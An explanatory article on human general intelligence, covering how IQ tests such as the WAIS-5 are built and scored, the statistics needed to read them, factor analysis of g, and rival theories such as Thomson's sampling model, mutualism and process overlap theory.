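# Human general intelligence: how it is measured, what explains it and how far it can extend

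## Intelligence tests, IQ scores and the statistics needed to read them

An intelligence test is a set of mental problems that an examiner gives to many people under the same conditions. The result is usually an IQ (intelligence quotient), a score that ranks a person against others of the same age on a scale with a mean of 100. Clinicians use IQ scores to diagnose intellectual disability, schools use them to place pupils, and researchers use them to study how people differ in reasoning, memory and knowledge. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others too, and psychologists call the statistical summary of that tendency general intelligence, or g. Almost every claim about g is based on test scores, so it helps to know what the tests involve and what a few statistics mean.

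### What a test session contains

The most widely used intelligence test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Its fifth edition, the WAIS-5, came out in 2024 and covers ages 16 to 90. A trained examiner gives one person a series of short tests, called subtests. The publisher's brochure, Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5*, lists a time of 45 minutes for the seven subtests used to calculate the IQ score. The fuller set of ten takes about an hour and gives separate scores for verbal comprehension, visual-spatial skill, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed.

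The seven tasks have little in common on the surface. In Vocabulary the person explains what words mean, and in Similarities they say what two things have in common. In Block Design they rebuild a pattern with coloured blocks within a time limit. In Matrix Reasoning they pick the piece that completes a pattern, and in Figure Weights they pick the shapes that would balance a pictured scale. In Digit Sequencing they listen to the examiner read out digits and repeat them in ascending order. In Coding they use a key that pairs digits with symbols, and copy the symbols as fast as possible.

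Publishers keep the real items secret, so these examples are invented. A Similarities item might be "In what way are a lighthouse and a road sign alike?", where "both guide travellers" is a better answer than "both are tall". In Digit Sequencing, the examiner might read out 6, 2, 9, 4, and the right answer is 2, 4, 6, 9. The next string is longer. A matrix item might show a grid with one, two and three black dots in the top row, one, two and three white squares in the middle row, and one striped triangle, two striped triangles and a gap in the bottom row. The answer is three striped triangles. Hard items combine several such rules.

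Raven's Progressive Matrices, another common test, consists of 60 multiple-choice puzzles like that last one, in order of increasing difficulty. It requires hardly any language and can be taken in a group, but it tests only one kind of problem.

### From mental age to a rank within an age group

The first workable scale came from Paris, where schools needed a way to pick out children for special classes. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, wanted at least ten varied tests that took no more than twenty minutes in total, starting with whether a child's eyes follow a lighted match. He tried to measure judgement and exclude the effects of schooling.

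Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon then sorted the tests by the age at which ordinary children pass them. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1913) gives the 1911 version in English. In that version, a child of three repeats two digits, a child of eight repeats five, and a fifteen-year-old repeats seven. To convert a child's results into an age, *The Development of Intelligence in the Child* (Binet and Simon, 1908) takes the highest age at which the child passed all the tests but one, then adds a year for every five tests passed beyond that. A seven-year-old named René passed all but one of the tests for his age and eight harder ones, which gave him an age of eight. Another boy of seven, tested the same day, got an age of five. Binet and Simon called the rule arbitrary and warned that a different one would have given quite different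 results.

The German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing this mental age by the child's actual age. Lewis Terman of Stanford University took up the idea in his American revision of the scale and, as New World Encyclopedia's *Lewis Terman* recounts, multiplied the result by 100. René's quotient would be 8/7 × 100, or 114, and the other boy's 71. (American eugenicists soon put the scale to uses of their own.)

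The quotient makes some sense for children but not for adults, because a forty-year-old who performs like a typical twenty-year-old would get an IQ of 50. The psychologist David Wechsler, whose first scale appeared in 1939, instead compared adults with people their own age. Every major test now does the same, so an IQ is no longer a quotient, despite its name.

To make that comparison, a publisher first tests a norm sample, a group chosen to resemble the population. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the WAIS-5 sample had 2,020 Americans, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. The examiner converts a person's points on each subtest into a scaled score, which shows where they fall within the person's age band. Scaled scores on the previous edition, the WAIS-IV, ran from 1 to 19 with an average of 10 (*Comparing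 Intellectual and Memory Abilities of Older Autistic Adults*). The examiner then adds up the scaled scores and looks up the IQ for that total.

Ordinary IQ scores are designed to compare people with others their own age, so they don't show differences between age groups. A seventy-year-old with an IQ of 100 has done as well as the average seventy-year-old, which may be much worse than the average student. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored all the adults in the WAIS-5 sample against people aged 25 to 34. On that scale, average processing speed from the mid-sixties onward was more than one standard deviation below that of people in their early twenties.

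### Standard deviation and the normal curve

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. For example, the scores 85, 95, 100, 105 and 115 have a mean of 100, and their distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15. The variance is the average of the squared distances, which is 100 here. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 10. Publishers set the IQ scale so that the standard deviation in the population is 15, which makes the variance 225.

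Test publishers also fit the scores to the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that heights roughly follow. Raw scores need not have that shape, so they rank the people in the norm sample and give each rank the score that a normal curve would assign to it. The bell shape of IQ is therefore mostly a product of the scoring and not a discovery about minds. Fitting the curve links each score to a fixed share of the population. About 68% of people score between 85 and 115, and about 95% between 70 and 130.

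| IQ | Standard deviations from the mean | Share of people scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2 | 97.7% |
| 85 | −1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 115 | +1 | 16% (1 in 6) |
| 130 | +2 | 2.3% (1 in 44) |
| 145 | +3 | 0.13% (1 in 740) |
| 160 | +4 | 0.003% (1 in 32,000) |

The figures in the bottom rows are somewhat doubtful. An age band of 180 people should include about four who score above 130 and most likely nobody above 145. Scores that high therefore depend more on the formula for the curve than on results from people the publisher tested, and almost no test data support scores far above 160.

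### Correlation and variance explained

A correlation, written r, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Each person's two scores are expressed as standard deviations above or below the mean and multiplied together, and r is the average of these products. Someone one standard deviation above the mean on both tests contributes +1, while someone one above on one test and one below on the other contributes −1. If the tests are unrelated, the products cancel out and r is near 0. Winter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the IQs of 186 people who took both the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5, about four weeks apart on average. For 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the children's version and the adult one, the correlation was 0.87.

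A correlation also lets us predict one test score from another. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on one will average one standard deviation above it on the other (2 × 0.5).

The square of the correlation is the share of variance explained, here 25%. Among people who all have the same score on the first test, the variance on the second is 25% smaller than in the population. On the IQ scale it falls from 225 to about 169, and the standard deviation falls from 15 to 13. Most psychologists would call a correlation of 0.5 large, yet knowing the first score only slightly narrows the range of likely second scores. Even the correlation of 0.92 between two editions of the same test, which explains 85% of the variance, leaves a standard deviation of about 6 points.

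A correlation of 0.3 can matter even though it explains only 9% of the variance, because the average difference it predicts depends on r, not on its square. People who score two standard deviations above the mean on the first test will average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the second, or 9 IQ points. This is a weak guide to one person's score, but an employer or a school choosing among thousands of people would notice the difference.

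"Explained" is an arithmetical term here and does not imply causation. For example, shoe size explains a fair amount of the variance in vocabulary among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

### Reliability, and one score worked through

Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that is not measurement error, such as the effect of a bad morning or a lucky guess. Binet and Simon thought children's attention so changeable that they called it absurd to judge a child on any single test. Researchers can estimate reliability by checking how well the parts of a test agree within one sitting, or by testing the same people twice and correlating the results. The WAIS-5 IQ has a reliability of 0.97 and a retest correlation of 0.93, the latter based on 201 people tested about 29 days apart. For the WAIS-IV the figures were 0.98 and 0.96, according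 to *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample*. Retest figures are usually lower because they also reflect changes in the person between the two days. Reliability is often reported as a correlation, but it is already a share of variance, so squaring it is a mistake.

Now take a person who scores 130 on a test with a reliability of 0.95. About 2.3% of people score higher, or 1 in 44. The typical size of the error in a single score, the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation times the square root of the unreliable share:

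15 × √(1 − 0.95) = 3.4 points

Roughly 95% of errors fall within two of these, so the usual report would be "130, with a range of 123 to 137".

What should this person expect on taking the test again? Slightly less than 130. The best estimate keeps 95% of the distance from the mean:

100 + 0.95 × 30 = 128.5

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens even when nobody's ability changes. A score of 130 may come from someone whose long-run average is 127 and who had a good day, or from someone whose average is 133 and who had a bad one. A good day is the more likely explanation, because the curve falls steeply there and more than twice as many people average 127 as 133. Scores below the mean tend to move up instead, so a person who scores 70 should expect 71.5.

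Retest scores would vary considerably around the expected 128.5, because the second sitting has its own measurement error. About 95% would fall between 119 and 138. With the WAIS-5's actual retest correlation of 0.93, the expected score is 128 and the range is a little wider. Practice raises scores, since people tend to do better on tasks they have already seen, and when the retest comes soon after the first test, this gain can outweigh the regression toward the mean.

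With less reliable tests, the effect is large enough to mislead people. Suppose a school picks out children who scored 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.7, gives them special lessons and tests them again. They will average 79 even if the lessons were worthless. Only a comparison group, chosen in the same way but not given the lessons, can separate this effect from any benefit of the lessons.

### Why 140 is not twice 70

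An IQ of 140 means that a person outscored about 99.6% of people of the same age, and an IQ of 70 means that a person outscored about 2.3%. The ratio of the two scores is meaningless because IQ scores express rank and don't count anything. The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and the ratio changes with them. Raymond Cattell, a British-American psychologist, gave his test a standard deviation of 24. On his scale the same two people score 164 and 52, so the ratio is more than three instead of two. Some raw results do allow ratios (eight digits recalled are twice as many as four), but converting them to ranks discards that information.

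It is harder to say whether even the gaps between scores are equal. Binet wrote in 1905 that his scale gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" and not a measure in the way that length is measured. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) reports that Terman underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell explains that a metre is the same amount whether it is added to ten metres or to a hundred, because lengths differ only in amount, but levels of intelligence may differ in kind. The picture test in Binet and Simon's scale illustrates this. Shown an engraving, a child of three names the objects in it, a child of seven describes what the people are doing, and an older child explains the situation, for example by saying that the man at the window is a prisoner. Each answer is better than the last, but there is no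 unit for judging whether the second step is as big as the first.

Michell concludes that intelligence tests rank people but do not measure their intelligence, a conclusion most psychometricians (specialists in mental measurement) do not accept. For many purposes, the dispute matters less than it seems to. Binet thought ranking was as good as measurement in practice, and stretching part of the scale without changing anyone's rank usually changes correlations only slightly. The dispute matters more for claims about the size of differences or gains. For instance, IQ scoring assumes that a gain of ten points from 70 is the same improvement as a gain of ten points from 130, but nobody has shown this.

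### Differences between people and abilities that everyone has

Binet and Simon noticed that nine-year-olds passed all the easy tests and none of the very hard ones, so only the tests in between distinguished one child from another. Test makers have since followed the same logic and dropped items that everybody passes, because an item with no variance cannot correlate with anything or help rank people. For example, pointing to one's nose on request was a good item for three-year-olds but is useless for adults.

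Some of the most impressive human abilities drop out this way. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation in a noisy room, recognise a friend from behind, and guess why a stranger on the stairs is crying, so an IQ score contains almost no information about abilities like these. The score measures a person's position relative to other people, not how capable humans are as a species. If everyone's reasoning improved enormously and by the same amount, the next norm sample would still have a mean IQ of 100.

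The same restriction applies to statistics calculated from the scores. Correlation, variance explained and reliability all describe differences within a particular group of people. A factor such as oxygen can be essential for thinking and still explain none of the variance in scores if everyone in the group gets the same amount of it.

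## Extracting a general factor from a battery of tests

When researchers give the same people many different mental tests, nearly all the correlations between the tests are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Some abilities could have been negatively correlated, for example if people who spent more time on arithmetic spent less time reading and became worse at it. In *If you are good at one intelligence task*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) collected scores on 62 tasks, far more than an ordinary battery contains. Of the 1,891 correlations between pairs of tasks, 98% were positive, and the average was 0.41. The few negative ones were close to zero. Even the task least related to the rest had an average correlation of 0.18 with them.

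Factor analysis describes many correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. To extract the general factor, g, a researcher chooses tests with varied content, gives them to a broad sample of people and correlates the scores. The researcher then fits a model in which one factor contributes to every test. The model gives each test a g loading, which is the correlation between that test and the factor. Finally, the researcher checks whether the model reproduces the observed correlations.

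### The calculation for four tests

Software does the fitting now, but the simplest case needs only a pocket calculator. Suppose four tests correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Vocabulary | Matrices | Arithmetic | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Matrices | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

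The English psychologist Charles Spearman, who invented the method, assumed that each score is the person's standing on g multiplied by the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test, which includes measurement error. He also assumed that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. Two tests then correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

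Call the loadings of the first three tests a, b and c. Then ab = 0.56, ac = 0.48 and bc = 0.42. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a²:

a² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so a = 0.8

The other loadings follow by division: 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 for Matrices, 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 for Arithmetic and 0.40/0.8 = 0.5 for Digit span. Calculating all four loadings uses four of the six correlations, so the remaining two can test the model. It correctly predicts a correlation of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 between Matrices and Digit span, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between Arithmetic and Digit span.

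Spearman later turned this check into a general rule. Split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations within the pairs. There are three ways to do it:

- 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings once, so under a one-factor model the products must be equal and the differences between them, called tetrad differences, must be zero. If Arithmetic and Digit span correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30, the first product would rise to 0.28 and the products would no longer be equal. The two tests would then share something besides g, perhaps skill with numbers.

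Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance due to g. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, so g accounts for an average of 43.5% of the variance in this battery. Real loadings vary just as much. In a Scottish sample that took an older edition of the Wechsler scale, Vocabulary had a loading of 0.83, Block Design 0.70 and the symbol-copying test 0.48.

Nobody can observe a person's g directly. The simplest estimate is the sum of their test scores, which for these four tests correlates with g at 0.87. More tests would give a better estimate, because the parts of the scores specific to each test tend to cancel out.

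### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman's first results, published in 1904, came from two English schools. At one, a preparatory school, 33 boys took part. He had their examination ranks in four subjects and a music teacher's ranking of those who took lessons. He also played the boys pairs of notes and asked which was higher. Older boys do better than younger ones at almost everything, so age alone would have made the school subjects correlate. Spearman therefore ranked each boy by the difference between his place in the school and his place in order of age.

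| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |
| g loading | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

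One factor fits these figures well. For the four school subjects, the three products are close, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. Pitch and music correlated at 0.40, slightly below the 0.44 that their loadings predict, so there is no sign that they also share a separate musical ear. Spearman concluded that whenever two mental activities are at all different, they correlate only because both draw on a single common function.

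Spearman had far too few children to establish that. Only 22 boys took music lessons, so a true correlation of anything from about 0 to 0.7 could easily have produced the observed 0.40. In the other school, 24 village children took tests of pitch, brightness and weight. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination at almost exactly 1. The correction divided by quantities that can't be estimated precisely from so few children, and one version of it gave 1.01, which is impossible for a real correlation.

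Spearman himself found that two Latin exercises had more in common with each other than g could account for, as did two French ones. Using larger and more varied batteries, other psychologists found many such clusters, and the tetrad differences were not zero. Verbal tests correlate with each other more strongly than their g loadings predict, and so do spatial tests. These findings refuted the theory that g is the only thing different tests share.

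### Thurstone's separate abilities

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 56 tests to university students and reported seven "primary mental abilities" instead of g. They were verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning.

Two people can analyse much the same kind of data and disagree about whether it contains a general factor, because the correlations don't determine the loadings when there is more than one factor. For example, an analyst can describe a battery of verbal and spatial tests with a general factor plus a contrast between verbal and spatial skill, or with a verbal factor and a spatial factor, and the two descriptions reproduce the correlations equally well. *Factor Models in Statistics*, a set of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, shows algebraically that infinitely many sets of loadings fit the same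 data unless the analyst adds restrictions. Rotation means moving from one of these sets to another. Thurstone rotated his factors until each test loaded heavily on one or two of them and hardly at all on the others.

At first Thurstone also required the factors to be uncorrelated. When he dropped that requirement, the pattern became cleaner, but the factors then correlated positively with one another. People with strong verbal ability, for example, tended to have strong spatial ability too. Thurstone had found the separate abilities he was looking for, but because they were correlated, a factor analysis of the abilities produced a general factor above them.

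### Carroll's survey and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

By the 1980s, researchers had published hundreds of factor analyses, using different methods and different names for what may have been the same abilities. John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 datasets with one consistent procedure and published the results in 1993. He arranged abilities in three levels, or strata. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, counts over 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and g at the top. Most of Carroll's data came from Europe and the English-speaking countries, judging by the list in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, and all of it dated from 1925 to 1987. His survey provides little evidence about how abilities are organised among people without much schooling.

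Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn had meanwhile developed a similar list of broad abilities. It began with fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and vocabulary, and skill in using them). Test publishers merged the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which now guides the design of most major intelligence tests. The five separate scores on the WAIS-5 correspond roughly to CHC broad abilities. The number of broad abilities keeps changing, and an updated version of the model has 16.

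Horn and Carroll disagreed about g, even though their theories share the name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC). Carroll believed in g, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction and left it out of his model. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded them to accept the joint name in 1999, mainly so that teams working on two test batteries could talk to each other. McGrew, who worked with both men, reports that the label annoyed them and recommends speaking of CHC "theories" in the plural.

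### Two ways of placing g in the model

Researchers can model g and broad abilities together in two ways. In a higher-order model, g influences the broad abilities, which influence test scores, so g affects a vocabulary score only through verbal ability. In a bifactor model, every test loads directly on g, and the broad factors account for whatever else the tests in a cluster share.

The higher-order model is stricter than the bifactor model because it requires all tests of the same ability to have the same ratio of g loading to separate ability loading. Suppose verbal ability loads 0.8 on g. The part of verbal ability independent of g then has a weight of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. A test that loads 0.9 on verbal ability has a g loading of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a separate verbal loading of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A test that loads 0.6 on verbal ability has loadings of 0.48 and 0.36. The ratio is 4 to 3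 for both tests, as it would be for any other verbal test.

Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, compared the two models on 58 datasets with 1.7 million test takers, and the bifactor model fitted better more than 90% of the time. This is not decisive, because the bifactor model is more flexible, which gives it an advantage even when it is false. In a simulation they cite by Grant Morgan and colleagues, the data were generated from a higher-order model, yet the bifactor model did better on the usual fit statistics in 64% to 83% of cases. Cucina and Byle argue that their own rate is too high for this bias to explain. But real batteries also contain small overlaps between tests that neither model includes, and other simulations show that these can favour the bifactor model too. The choice of model usually matters little for estimating g, but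 it matters more for scoring verbal ability with g taken out.

### Whether different batteries give the same g

g would be of little use if it depended heavily on which tests a researcher picked. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues examined this with adults who had taken three batteries, 42 tests in all, and found that the g factors of the three batteries correlated almost perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The g factors all correlated at 0.95 or higher, except with that of a Cattell test consisting of four similar matrix tasks, where the lowest correlation was 0.77.

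This is strong evidence that a broad battery measures much the same g whichever tests it contains. People can still score differently on different batteries, because the correlations are between factors, with measurement error and test-specific skills removed. If two batteries like the four-test example measured exactly the same g, their total scores would still correlate at only about 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.75. The batteries also came from psychologists with broadly similar ideas of what a mental test looks like, so the finding can't show that g covers abilities none of them thought to test.

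### How extraction goes wrong

Small or narrow batteries are the most obvious problem. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) drew small batteries at random from the same 42 tests and added one further test to each. The general score from these batteries correlated with g from the full set at 0.93 on average when eight tests were drawn, 0.89 with four and 0.81 with two. Individual loadings varied much more. When two tests were drawn, the loading of Block Design ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. A numerical test had a higher loading when the battery happened to include other tests with numbers, because some of what looked like g was numerical skill.

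A sample with a narrow range of ability makes g look weaker than it is. Suppose the students at a selective university have half the general population's variance in g, while the specific parts of their scores vary as usual. In the four-test example, the correlation between Vocabulary and Matrices falls from 0.56 to 0.39, and g's share of the variance in scores falls from 44% to 29%. Thurstone tested students, which is probably one reason he missed the general factor. Mixing ages without adjusting for age makes g look stronger on most tests.

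Many researchers also use principal component analysis as if it were factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that has the largest possible variance. The method doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each, so it counts some of the specific variance and error as general. For the four tests above, the first component accounts for 57% of the variance instead of 44%, and Digit span's loading rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Major found a similar gap with real tests, 52% against 40%. In a survey that Major cites, 27 of 55 exploratory analyses published between 1994 and 2006 used the first component as g.

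A large first component is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any set of positively correlated variables has one. The average correlation alone sets a minimum for its size. With 62 tasks and an average correlation of 0.41, the first component must cover at least 42% of the variance:

(1 + 61 × 0.41) / 62 = 0.42

Erceg and colleagues' actual figure was 45%, so it adds almost nothing to the finding that the tasks correlate. Proper factor analysis has the same problem. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no common cause behind them, and fitted a single factor to each. On average, the factor described 47% of the variance. The data can contradict only the positive manifold itself or a specific model that predicts particular correlations, such as Spearman's.

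### The charge of reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Factor analysis turns a table of correlations into a number, he argued, and psychologists then talked about the number as if it were a substance in the head that some people have more of. Gould added that rotation makes g optional, since Thurstone's factors describe the same correlations without it.

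The argument from rotation is the weaker part. Removing g from the first level of the analysis leaves abilities that correlate with one another, and those correlations still need explaining. A statistic can also be meaningful even if it is abstract. In Shalizi's essay, a factor analysis of car models produces a main factor that is roughly the size of the car, which is a useful summary even though size is not a physical part of a car.

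But Gould was right that the calculation cannot show what g is. McGrew distinguishes psychometric g, the factor found by the analysis, from theoretical g, whatever in the brain produces that factor, and complains that researchers often confuse them. Even Carroll, who thought g probably had a biological basis, wrote after his survey that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact". Most defenders of g now accept the distinction and claim only that the factor is a stable summary of how people differ. A single property of the brain could produce the same loadings, but so could many independent ones, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916.

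## Testing rival explanations of the general factor

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations of the positive manifold. Spearman, and later the American psychologist Arthur Jensen, thought a single property of the brain affects performance on every test. Thomson thought tests correlate because they use overlapping sets of small, independent processes. According to mutualism, a theory from 2006, abilities start out independent and become correlated because growth in one promotes growth in others. According to process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, many tests depend on the same few processes for controlling attention, and a weakness in any of these processes lowers scores.

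### A single cause

Spearman called the common cause mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. If the theory is right, some measurable property should correlate almost perfectly with g after correction for measurement error, and changing that property should change every ability. Many properties correlate with g to some degree, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) points out that none has been accepted as its cause. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since the right property may be hard to measure.

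On this view, g is a reflective factor, meaning it causes the scores, as a room's temperature causes the readings on several thermometers. The other three theories make g a formative factor, an index calculated from its parts. A share index summarises how companies are doing but doesn't make them profitable. *What Is IQ?* concludes from process overlap theory that IQ is an index of specific abilities. A formative g can still predict grades or job performance, so successful prediction doesn't show that g is a cause.

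### Thomson's overlapping samples

Thomson attacked Spearman's interpretation for decades, in what Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, calls a fusillade more than a debate. His alternative takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the mind contains N small processes, all independent, and each adds one unit of variance to any test that uses it. One test uses a random share p of the pool and another uses a random share q. Their variances are then pN and qN. On average they have pqN processes in common, and their covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their means) equals that number. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

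r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Every pair of tests correlates positively in this model, even though nothing affects all the processes. If Vocabulary uses 64% of the pool and Matrices 49%, they correlate at √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, as in the four-test example in the previous section. Shares of 36% for Arithmetic and 25% for Digit span reproduce the rest of that table. Each test's g loading is the square root of its share, and g is the sum of all the processes in the pool.

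Jensen and the British psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they ought to use few processes. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks look nearly identical, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and his co-authors doubt that all these findings are robust. In any case, how a task looks is a poor guide to how many processes it uses. A 64% share for Vocabulary also seems less strange if the pool contains only processes in which people differ.

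### Mutualism

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed their model from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another. Abilities might do the same. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary may find it easier to break a reasoning problem into parts, and a child who reasons well may work out more word meanings from context. Each ability grows according to this equation, in which the sum covers all the other abilities:

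dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ its growth rate, and Kᵢ the level it would reach alone, given the person's biological resources for it. Mᵢⱼ is the coupling, or how much ability j helps ability i. The first term gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when the two terms cancel, which happens when

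xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In matrix notation, the equilibrium for all the abilities together is x = (I − M)⁻¹K. With two abilities and a coupling of 0.5 in each direction, it becomes:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁

Solving these equations gives x₁ = (4K₁ + 2K₂)/3 and x₂ = (2K₁ + 4K₂)/3, so each adult ability depends on both resources. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and each has variance 1, each ability has variance (16 + 4)/9 = 20/9, and their covariance is (4 × 2 + 2 × 4)/9 = 16/9. The correlation between the abilities is therefore 16/20, or 0.8, even though the resources are uncorrelated.

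A coupling of 0.5 is very strong, but much weaker couplings are enough in larger sets of abilities. With sixteen abilities and couplings of only 0.05, the same algebra gives correlations of 0.51. When van der Maas and his co-authors simulated 1,000 people this way, a single factor fitted the scores well. This result held when they made some couplings zero or negative. When they made couplings stronger within clusters of abilities than between them, they got correlated group factors with a general factor above them, much as in real test batteries.

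In this model, an ability can have a high g loading because it helps many others or because many others help it, so the loadings alone don't show which abilities are worth training.

### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway updated Thomson's idea with findings on working memory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) explains that a test item typically requires several processes. Some are specific to a domain such as words or shapes. Others work across domains, and these are mainly executive processes, which control attention. No single process contributes to every item on every test.

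In Thomson's model, strengths and weaknesses add up, so a strong process can make up for a weak one. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) describes a different rule, under which a person can compensate for a weak process with others from the same domain, but not for a weak executive process with a strong one.

To illustrate such a bottleneck with invented numbers, suppose an item has an executive part and a verbal part, and the chance of solving it is the product of the chances of managing each. For someone with a 0.3 chance on the executive part, improving the chance on the verbal part from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from 0.15 to 0.27. For someone with a 0.9 chance on the executive part, the same improvement raises it from 0.45 to 0.81, a gain three times as large. Specific skills therefore make more difference to people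 with strong executive processes, whose scores in different domains should diverge more, making g weaker among high scorers.

### Why the correlations cannot decide

| Explanation | One way to get a correlation of 0.8 | Effect of permanently raising one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Both tests have a g loading of 0.89 | None on other abilities, unless g itself changed |
| Sampling | Each test uses a random 80% of the pool | Immediate gains on tests that use the same processes |
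| Mutualism | Two abilities have independent resources and a coupling of 0.5 | Gradual gains in the abilities it helps |
| Process overlap | Both tests depend heavily on the same executive processes | Gains across domains if an executive process improved |

Thomson's formula makes each correlation a product of two loadings, just as Spearman's does, because √(pq) is √p times √q. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) reports that his model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, although they describe very different brains. Mutualism with equal couplings implies the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings. Some versions of mutualism match no factor model, such as one in which the abilities form a circle and each helps only its neighbours. But the theory doesn't require any particular pattern. Process overlap theory is also flexible, because researchers can vary which processes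 each test uses.

### Whether abilities help one another grow

Repeated testing of the same people gives the most direct evidence on mutualism. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three models of how the scores changed. In the first, growth in g raised both scores. In the second, reasoning improved vocabulary but not the reverse, as in Cattell's theory that people invest fluid intelligence in acquiring knowledge. In the third, the mutualism model, each improved the other. The mutualism model fitted far better than the other two. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardised effect of 0.20), and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary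 (0.14).

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at about six, seven and eight. The earlier paper had predicted stronger effects at younger ages, and the new estimates were higher, at 0.33 and 0.45 for vocabulary's effect on reasoning and 0.22 and 0.28 for the reverse. The researchers also simulated data in which only g grew. Their method correctly selected the g model in 999 of 1,000 simulations, so it wasn't biased towards mutualism in that comparison.

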